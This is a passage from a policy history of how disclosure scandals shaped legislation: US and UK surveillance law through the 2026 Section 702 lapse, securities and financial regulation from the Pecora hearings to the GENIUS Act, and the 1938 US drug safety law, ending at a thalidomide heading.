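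The act also protected companies that had already helped the NSA. Customers had brought about 40 lawsuits against them. Some drew on the account of Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had seen a secret room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the agency. The act required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the surveillance. Supporters thought it unfair to punish firms for trusting the government in an emergency, and feared that firms would refuse to help next time. Opponents replied that the lawsuits were the best remaining chance of learning what had happened. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009.

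Congress also required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad, which had previously needed only the attorney general's approval, and told inspectors general to review the old programme. Still, the exposure led Congress to give the agencies a firmer legal basis for much of what they had been doing in secret.

### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret order that made Verizon give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described how the NSA used Section 702 to obtain data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, was the source for these reports.

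The two programmes rested on different laws. The phone records came under Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court had secretly accepted that every American's call records could be relevant, because an analyst might need any of them later. Few members of Congress had realised they were voting to allow this.

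A new watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had received its first full-time chair weeks before Snowden's disclosures. It has five members and access to classified files. Within a fortnight of the disclosures, the Brennan Center and 33 other groups had asked the board to press for publication of the programmes' legal basis, according to the centre's *Letter to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Urging Transparency* (2013). In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the phone-records programme was illegal and should end. It found no threat to the country in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Intelligence officials compared the programme to insurance, worth having even in years without a claim, and stressed that analysts looked at only a tiny part of the data.

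Seven weeks after the disclosure, a first attempt to cut off the programme's funding failed in the House by 205 votes to 217. Sponsors introduced the USA FREEDOM Act that October, but in November 2014 it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Section 215 was still due to expire at the end of May 2015 under its sunset clause. On 7 May a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised the bulk collection. Senate leaders who wanted a simple renewal could not find the votes, and the section lapsed for two days before President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, just under 24 months after the disclosure.

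After that, the phone companies kept the records. To get them, the government had to apply to the surveillance court with a specific search term, such as a phone number, and show reasonable suspicion that the term was linked to international terrorism. The court could then order the companies to hand over records of calls to and from that number, and of calls to and from the people it had connected with. A company could contest the order. The act also created a panel of outside lawyers whom the court should normally bring in when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and required the government to review the court's important opinions for publication.

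Under the narrower programme, the NSA still collected 534 million call records in 2017, with only 40 targets. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the call records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent records it had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme early in 2019. The oversight board later put the cost at $100 million over four years and found that the programme had given the FBI new information only twice.

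Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The Justice Department's inspector general had just found serious errors in FISA applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the findings turned many Republicans against FISA. Both chambers passed renewal bills, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped the final vote. Critics got more than they had won in 2015, for reasons that had little to do with Snowden's disclosures.

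The USA FREEDOM Act left Section 702, the other programme that Snowden exposed, mostly unchanged. Congress had renewed it in 2012, so it was not due to expire until the end of 2017.

### Britain legalises bulk collection

Snowden's documents also showed that the British signals agency, GCHQ, was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic across the Atlantic. The *Guardian* published that on 21 June 2013. Britain's main response, the Investigatory Powers Act, became law on 29 November 2016, 41 months later. (Snowden also affected European data protection law, which a later section covers.)

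In Britain too, courts and an expiry date pushed legislators to act. The European Union's highest court struck down rules on keeping phone and internet records in April 2014. Parliament hurried through a replacement in July, which was to expire at the end of 2016. The home secretary, Theresa May, published a draft of the permanent law in November 2015 and revealed the same day that the security service MI5 had been collecting the nation's phone records in bulk under a vaguely worded 1984 law.

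Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly authorised bulk interception, bulk hacking of equipment and the bulk collection of communications data. In return, it added a check known as the double lock. A minister must consider an agency's warrant application necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must then approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect, except in some urgent cases. Companies can contest certain kinds of order they are told to carry out. People who suspect surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving it, which is easier than suing in the United States. Ministers presented the act as bringing existing powers into the open. Civil liberties groups objected that it left mass collection in place and made internet companies keep a year of records on the sites and services their customers connect to.

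The act is still in force. In 2018 the High Court ruled part of the data-retention scheme incompatible with EU law, and the government tightened access to the records. A 2024 amendment relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy.

Legislatures have therefore tended to legalise the surveillance that a scandal exposed, though not always. They did so in the American law of 2008, the British law of 2016 and part of the 1978 act, which authorised wiretaps of foreign agents that presidents had previously ordered on their own authority. Bulk phone records are the exception. The most convincing explanation is that officials could point to intelligence successes from intercepted messages but not from phone records. Critics had also proposed a workable alternative, leaving the records with the phone companies, so hesitant legislators had an option besides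 keeping the programme or ending it without a replacement.

### Renewing Section 702

Supporters of Section 702 have a strong case that it is useful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) says that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained NSA information collected under Section 702. Critics object that the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, though it would need one to intercept that person's messages directly. Most of them do not want to stop the collection of foreigners' messages.

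Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018, with a rule that the FBI must get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. The rule covered so few searches that it had little effect. In 2023 the government published a surveillance court opinion describing how the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times, including in searches on racial justice protesters and people it suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In effect, court supervision had led to another disclosure scandal. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 vote.

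The renewal President Biden signed that month lasted only two years. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in it. FBI staff now need approval before searching the collected data for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. The act also widened the range of companies that must cooperate and allowed collection on the drug trade. FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The oversight board's staff think the reforms are working but worry that fear of making mistakes now keeps agents from running searches they should. Critics reply that the checks are still internal to the government and that a later administration could apply them less carefully.

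Section 702 came up for renewal again on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House lost votes on a five-year extension and on the 18-month extension that President Trump wanted (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026), and Congress extended the section by ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate would not take up that bill, and both chambers agreed to another extension, to 12 June, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

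A compromise seemed close in early June. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job, and it expired on 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) describes this as the program's first lapse since 2008.

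Collection did not stop, because the court had approved a year of surveillance in March and the law keeps such approvals valid after the section expires, in this case until 17 March 2027. According to Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, supporters now hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill during the lame duck session (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants a renewal before January, expecting "a very different 702" from the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On 18 November negotiators had still not decided whether to include a renewal in the defence bill.

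### The oversight board loses its members

The board that criticised the phone-records programme in 2014 has been much less durable than the surveillance court. It needs three of its five members for a quorum, and by early 2017 it was so short of members that its staff were preparing to work without a quorum (The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017)). Its membership recovered the following year. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

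Two of the three sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)), but an appeals court suspended the ruling and then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission. The justices ruled 6 to 3 on 29 June 2026 that the president may remove that agency's commissioners at will (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026)). The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence.

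The board's favourable assessment of Section 702 in April 2026 was therefore a staff report that no quorum had voted on. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as the work of one member. The underlying figures come from the agencies and may well be right, but the board no longer has members from both parties to vouch for them. The board weakened this much even though Congress never abolished it or reduced its legal powers.

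### Secrecy, court rulings and deadlines

Secrecy delayed these laws by more than the lag shows. The telegram programme ran for about 30 years before it was exposed, and the *New York Times* held back its wiretapping story for roughly a year at the White House's request. Secrecy also blocked legal challenges. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later, Snowden leaked the Verizon order, which gave that company's customers the proof they needed to challenge the phone-records programme.

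The government can still control what evidence the public sees during a debate over renewing Section 702. The surveillance court's March 2026 opinion remained secret that autumn, although a legal deadline for releasing it had passed (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. While the opinion is classified, nobody outside government can check that accusation, and Congress may have to vote on renewal before the public learns what the court objected to.

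Court rulings mattered most when they made the existing arrangement unworkable for the agencies, as the surveillance court's secret decision did in 2007 and the appeals court's did in May 2015. Rulings that only confirmed a past violation tended to come too late. A second appeals court found the phone-records programme illegal in September 2020, after the NSA had abandoned it, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's old interception rules in 2021, after Parliament had replaced them.

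A sunset clause favours whichever side minds a lapse less, which is not always the reformers. In 2015 critics were content to let Section 215 expire, so its supporters had to accept the USA FREEDOM Act. In February 2008 the temporary wiretapping law expired because the House refused to protect the phone companies, but many members could not tolerate a long gap, and the companies got their protection within five months. The approval that runs until March 2027 makes the present lapse easier to tolerate, so both sides are under less pressure to settle.

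Letting a power expire can also remove its safeguards. The June lapse repealed both Section 702 and the 2008 requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order would rest on the president's authority alone, as did the surveillance the *New York Times* exposed in 2005.

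## Finance: securities law, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Financial scandals mostly expose private companies, and Congress can subpoena a company's records far more easily than it can get a spy agency to declassify its own. This may be one reason some financial laws have passed much faster than surveillance laws. Congress passed major statutes after the banking hearings of 1933, the bribery revelations of the 1970s, the collapse of Enron in 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, but the collapses of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and of Silicon Valley Bank did not lead to comparable ones.

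### The Pecora hearings and the Acts of 1933 and 1934

Share prices in New York collapsed on 24 and 29 October 1929, but the Senate did not begin an inquiry until March 1932. President Hoover wanted one after hearing that speculators planned to push prices down for profit, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. The first witness was Richard Whitney, the stock exchange's president, who assured senators that "The Exchange is a perfect institution." Bankers refused to hand over records, and the inquiry made little progress for eleven months.

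The committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel in January 1933. He had only a few weeks to hold hearings before its mandate expired on 4 March (The American Prospect (2026)). Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, began testifying on 21 February. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, the hearings revealed that Mitchell had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. They also revealed that the bank had raised $50 million from investors without telling them that the money would go into the Cuban sugar industry, where its own loans had gone bad. The office says Mitchell had broken no law, but he resigned soon after testifying.

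President Roosevelt signed the Securities Act on 27 May 1933, three months after Mitchell's testimony and 43 months after the crash. He signed the Banking Act, usually called Glass-Steagall, on 16 June. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2021), the Senate had passed it while the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. was testifying. The Securities Exchange Act became law on 6 June 1934, 15 months after Mitchell's testimony and 55 months after the crash.

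The two securities laws rely on mandatory disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must first publish its accounts and explain what it will do with the money. The regulator checks that the filing is complete but does not judge whether the investment is good. Investors can sue over false statements. The 1934 Act also required regular reports from companies whose shares already trade, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the market. Glass-Steagall separated ordinary banking from selling securities and created federal deposit insurance.

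Little of this was new in 1933. States had regulated share sales since 1911, and Roosevelt's advisers borrowed heavily from British company law. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for deposit insurance since 1886. The three months between the hearings and the signing also make Pecora's influence look greater than it was, because Roosevelt took office in that time, with large majorities in both chambers and a party platform that had promised disclosure to investors. The hearings probably made the laws stricter and harder to oppose, but Congress would likely have passed some securities law without them.

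### Foreign bribes and the 1977 Act

While investigating illegal campaign contributions after Watergate, the SEC found that companies kept secret funds and used some of the money to bribe foreign officials. This became widely known in April 1975, when the press reported that the fruit company United Brands had paid $1.25 million to get Honduras to lower its tax on banana exports. In February 1976 a Senate subcommittee under Frank Church, who was also leading the intelligence inquiry, heard that the aircraft maker Lockheed had paid off politicians in Japan and Europe. The SEC offered leniency to companies that investigated themselves and reported the results. More than 400 companies eventually admitted to questionable payments totaling more than $300 million.

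President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977, 32 months after the United Brands story and 22 months after the Lockheed hearings. Almost everyone in Congress condemned the bribes, but President Ford wanted to make companies report such payments rather than make the payments a crime. The Senate passed a ban 86 to 0 in September 1976, but the House ran out of time to consider it. A change of president removed the obstacle to the ban, as it did for the surveillance law of 1978.

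The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. It also requires public companies to keep accurate books and internal controls, which are routine checks on who can approve and record a payment. The accounting rules came from the SEC, whose investigators had found bribes disguised as ordinary expenses. Because these rules apply to all of a company's transactions, they became a general tool against false accounts.

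American companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes. Congress narrowed the offence somewhat in 1988, but it also asked the president to seek an international agreement, and most rich countries signed a treaty against foreign bribery in 1997. Businesses bound by the rule thus had a reason to want it extended to their competitors rather than repealed.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

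On 16 October 2001 the energy company Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Within weeks it admitted that it had overstated its profits for years, partly by hiding debts in partnerships run by its finance chief, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client.

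Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, describes what Congress did next. The House passed a fairly mild Republican bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90, after rejecting a stricter Democratic version by 202 to 219. In the Democratic-controlled Senate, Republicans on the banking committee offered more than 100 amendments to a tougher bill from the committee's chairman, Paul Sarbanes. By June the bill's opponents thought the Enron scandal no longer put enough pressure on Congress to act, and the Democratic leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess.

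Then, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom revealed that it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses. The stock market was already falling, and an election was four months away. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. On 25 July the House approved the final text 423 to 3 and the Senate approved it 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

Sarbanes-Oxley became law nine and a half months after Enron's announcement but only 35 days after WorldCom's. Enron is the right event to treat as the trigger, since it led to the hearings and both bills. But WorldCom largely determined the law's content, because it allowed the stricter Senate bill to replace the House one. If the WorldCom scandal had broken a year later, Congress might have passed a weaker law or none in that term.

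Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting profession largely policed itself. Now firms that audit public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Only two members may be accountants, a limit that Senator Paul Sarbanes negotiated with Michael Enzi, the Senate's only certified public accountant, in return for Enzi's support. The act also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

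Sarbanes-Oxley also made executives personally responsible for their company's reports. The chief executive and finance chief must certify that each periodic report is free of serious misstatements and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison. Section 404 requires managers to publish an assessment of those controls every year and the outside auditor to give an opinion on them.

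Most of these ideas were older than the scandal. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had tried to ban much of auditors' consulting work in 2000, but the accounting profession had defeated most of the plan with help from members of both parties. Levitt and a former aide now advised the Democrats who wrote the bills. President Bush had proposed personal certification in March 2002, and the SEC ordered the largest companies to begin it in June. Other provisions got very little scrutiny. Senators passed a floor amendment banning company loans to executives without debate, although both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose them.

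### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The 2008 crisis was mainly a disaster, in which house prices fell, mortgage investments lost value and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Several disclosure scandals followed over the next 19 months. In December 2008 the fund manager Bernard Madoff confessed to a fraud that SEC staff had failed to catch despite detailed warnings since 2000. In March 2010 a court-appointed examiner described how Lehman had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its books to make its debts look smaller. On 16 April 2010 the SEC accused Goldman Sachs of selling a mortgage investment without telling buyers that a fund betting against it had helped design it.

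President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure and three months after the SEC sued Goldman. The Goldman suit did not start the legislation, since the House had already passed its version in December 2009, by 223 votes to 202. The suit may have helped in the Senate, which passed its bill five weeks later. The final votes were 237 to 192 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate, far closer than those on Sarbanes-Oxley, and nearly all Republicans voted against the act.

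Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Its Volcker rule limits banks' trading for their own profit. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other loans. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the bureau to a proposal that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published in 2007, before the crisis.

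Sarbanes-Oxley had protected employees of public companies from retaliation for reporting fraud, and Dodd-Frank added a financial reward. A person whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Such rewards had precedents, most recently a 2006 law that rewards people who report large-scale tax evasion. The SEC had paid more than $2 billion in rewards by the end of September 2024.

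### Whether a crisis produces bad law

Romano argues that Congress filled Sarbanes-Oxley with old proposals in a panic, without checking whether they worked. In the first seven months of 2002, 471 of 613 business stories on the main evening news programmes concerned corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 a year earlier. Few legislators wanted to be seen opposing a bill amid such coverage, and the business lobbies that might have pointed out its flaws had lost their credibility. Only 28 senators mentioned audit committees, executive loans or certification during the floor debate, and most of them just listed the provisions.

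The research available at the time gave little support to some of these measures. One requires every member of a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to be independent. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) found no study that linked such independence to better company performance. On the requirement that executives certify financial reports, one study found that share prices did not react when companies met or missed the SEC's deadline, while another found that early certification was good news for investors in banks. Romano would have made the governance rules optional, or attached a sunset clause to crisis legislation.

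This criticism covers less of the act than its title suggests. Romano's review of the evidence leaves out the new audit board, which legislators did debate at length. The certification studies also did not test whether the threat of prison deters executives from lying, although deterrence was the rule's main purpose. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, agreed that the drafting was uneven but thought corporate governance had improved. Brown argued that scholars attacked the act so fiercely partly because it contradicted their belief that competition between states already produced good company law.

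In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, John Coffee (2012) accepts that laws passed after a crash contain mistakes but denies that Congress would do better by waiting. He argues that the industry wins in normal times because investors are scattered, while banks and accounting firms are few and well organised, an imbalance Patashnik also described. In Coffee's account, a crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the public. Once anger fades, regulators apply the new law hesitantly and Congress begins to cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

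Romano and Coffee agree on most of the history but disagree about what happens when there is no crisis. Romano expects careful deliberation, while Coffee expects the industry to get its way. Levitt's defeat in 2000 supports Coffee. There was no panic that year, and the accounting profession stopped the proposal mainly through its influence in Congress. A sunset clause would also have suited the industry, which would only have needed to block renewal. But Romano is right that old proposals often fit a new scandal badly. The Volcker rule is one example, since even Coffee concedes that the trading it restricts did not cause the 2008 crisis.

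A crash alone may not be enough to produce a law. In October 1987, share prices had their largest one-day fall up to that time, but no major regulation followed. Romano points out that this crash, unlike those of 1929 and 2002, came without a scandal. The SEC had a proposal ready to take over the regulation of financial derivatives, but rival congressional committees protected the existing regulator. A single case cannot prove that the lack of a scandal was the reason no major regulation followed.

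### Measured costs and benefits

Most early complaints about Sarbanes-Oxley concerned the cost of Section 404. An SEC survey published in 2009 put the average annual cost of compliance at $2.9 million per company before regulators relaxed the auditing rules in 2007, and $2.3 million afterwards. Small companies paid less in total but much more relative to their size. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below Section 404's initial threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those above it reported their earnings more cautiously but paid much higher audit fees, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies.

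Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But they also estimated that some of these companies failed to find or fix weak controls and lost $719 million in earnings as a result. The earnings estimate depends on assumptions about how those companies would otherwise have performed.

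John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved and that compliance costs had fallen over time, but they could not say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Nearly all large companies came under the law at once, which left researchers without a good comparison group. Dodd-Frank is even harder to assess. The largest banks roughly doubled their capital relative to their risks after the crisis, but international rules agreed in the same period required much of that increase.

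### The exemptions of 2012 and the rollback of 2018

Coffee finds that the laws of the 1930s stayed mostly untouched until the 1980s, when regulators began to loosen the rules on share sales and on what banks could do. Congress ended Glass-Steagall's separation of banks from securities firms in 1999, but deposit insurance, the disclosure duties and the SEC all survive.

Congress began to narrow Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, when Dodd-Frank permanently exempted the smallest public companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. In April 2012 Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies", those with annual revenue below $1 billion, for up to five years after they first sell shares to the public. Supporters argued that the cost of the audit requirement discouraged young companies from listing. Congress kept executive certification and the audit board.

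Dodd-Frank was weakened more than Sarbanes-Oxley, and faster. The act told regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage reckless risks, but they had still not adopted a rule when Coffee wrote in 2018. After a business group sued, a court struck down an SEC rule that made it easier for shareholders to nominate directors. In May 2018 President Trump signed a bipartisan law that raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which freed about two dozen banks from the stricter rules. Almost everyone, including Coffee, thought $50 billion had been too low. But Countrywide, the mortgage lender whose loans did so much damage before 2008, would have fallen between the two thresholds, and Coffee warned that banks of that size still needed close supervision.

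Coffee suggests several reasons why Dodd-Frank weakened within a few years, while the earlier laws lasted for decades. Voters understand fraud but have no opinion on a bank's leverage ratio, and looser bank rules offer the prospect of easier loans. Control of Congress also shifts between parties. The European Union reformed its financial rules more slowly after 2008 but had undone much less by 2018, perhaps because no single election there can replace everyone in charge.

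### Silicon Valley Bank and FTX

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023, which put it in the range Coffee had worried about. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. After it announced losses, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. A Federal Reserve review that April found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them. The review partly blamed the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own looser rules. Their effect is uncertain because official stress tests at the time focused on recessions and falling interest rates, so the bank might have passed them.

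Congress passed no law in response that term. Within days, Senator Warren proposed restoring the old threshold. In June the Senate banking committee voted 21 to 2 for a milder bill that would let regulators recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but it never reached a floor vote. The government had guaranteed every deposit two days after the failure, so few ordinary customers lost money or had reason to demand a law. The scandal was also as much about the regulators as the bank, and the regulators could already tighten many of the rules themselves.

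FTX hurt far more people. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of the weak finances of FTX's sister trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

In August 2022, before FTX collapsed, senators from both parties proposed a bill to put a federal regulator in charge of trading platforms like it. Because Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, it looked after the collapse as if it had been written to suit FTX, and it died with that Congress. A pending proposal may therefore be of little use after a scandal if the disgraced company was its best-known supporter.

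The GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency, became law on 18 July 2025, 32 months after FTX failed. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish monthly reports on those assets. Their chief executive and finance chief must certify the reports, a duty similar to one in Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act would not have stopped FTX, an exchange, from taking its customers' deposits. A bill covering exchanges had passed only the House when the GENIUS Act became law. The industry had spent heavily on the 2024 elections and wanted stablecoin legislation because federal rules would make the tokens more respectable. FTX is best treated as a negative case, because the law that followed covered the same industry but did not address the conduct the scandal exposed.

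### The regulators in 2025 and 2026

Congress came close to abolishing the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2025. The House voted in May to give the board's work to the SEC in a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget measure. The board has since become smaller and more cautious. It proposed rescinding some quality-control standards from 2024, including one that made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). If the SEC approves, its 2027 budget will be $350 million, down from about $400 million in 2025. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget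 for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Inspections continue, and a narrower focus may suit a smaller budget, but the board will have less reason to pursue bad audits that have not yet cost investors anything.

The consumer bureau has faced a more direct attack. Its designers let it draw money from the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress could not cut off its funding in the annual budget. But the bureau's own leadership has to request that money, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop requesting it and to dismiss up to 90% of the staff. That July, Congress also cut the maximum the bureau can draw by almost half. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled the attempt to halt its funding unlawful, as two other judges had already done (Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt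 to halt CFPB funding*).

In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let the administration immediately cut about two-thirds of the bureau's staff. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) describes other means officials have used, such as ordering all employees to move to Washington, which will probably lead many to resign. The courts have kept the bureau open, but they can do much less to make it investigate lenders.

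Foreign-bribery law has weakened without any change to its text. On 10 February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening new cases for 180 days, arguing that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. The department resumed in June 2025 with guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, national security or bribes that took business from an identifiable American company. That November it settled with a Guatemalan telephone company for more than $118 million. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that pays a bribe in 2026 could still face prosecution under the next president.

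## Pharmaceuticals: sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx

Drug law goes further than the disclosure rules of securities law, because a company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Some people want a similar system for AI models. Congress built the drug approval system through laws passed in 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal, and in 2007 it gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The 1962 law, which did most to create the modern system, followed the thalidomide disaster, which the United States had largely escaped.

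### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what followed. Shipments began in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Tulsa, and it soon identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The company had already telegraphed its customers to ask for the product back, but had not told them that it could kill. It sent a clearer warning only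 when the FDA insisted.

The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but they had legal grounds to seize it only because it was labeled an "elixir". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

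President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the warnings. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original bill on 12 June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft it, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of patent medicines opposed the bill, as did apple growers who disliked limits on pesticide residues and publishers who feared losing advertising. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA police some advertising.

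None of these versions required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had kept to the FDA's traditional job of catching bad products after they went on sale, and Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a full licensing system. He also admitted that the deaths might well have happened even if the 1933 bill had passed. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and a House committee added a similar one to the main bill. The idea had a precedent in a 1902 law on vaccines and similar products. *History of Federal Regulation*, written by critics of the FDA, traces that law to the deaths of children the year before.

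The new section required a manufacturer to send the government its evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. The manufacturer could start selling the drug after 60 days unless officials refused the application or asked for more time, so officials who missed the deadline had in effect approved the drug.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine the common claim that new regulation follows tragedies. Cavers's details support this claim only in part. The industries expected some law to pass and mostly fought over how strict it would be, because they might have lost their customers' trust by defeating the bill outright. The public hardly noticed the bill. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

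Congress kept fighting over the bill after the deaths. On 1 June 1938 the House passed a version that would have let any federal district court block the FDA's regulations, which the agriculture secretary considered worse than having no new law. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened it. The deaths therefore explain the section on new drugs and probably sped up the vote, but they explain little of the rest of the act.

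### Thalidomide and the law of October 1962

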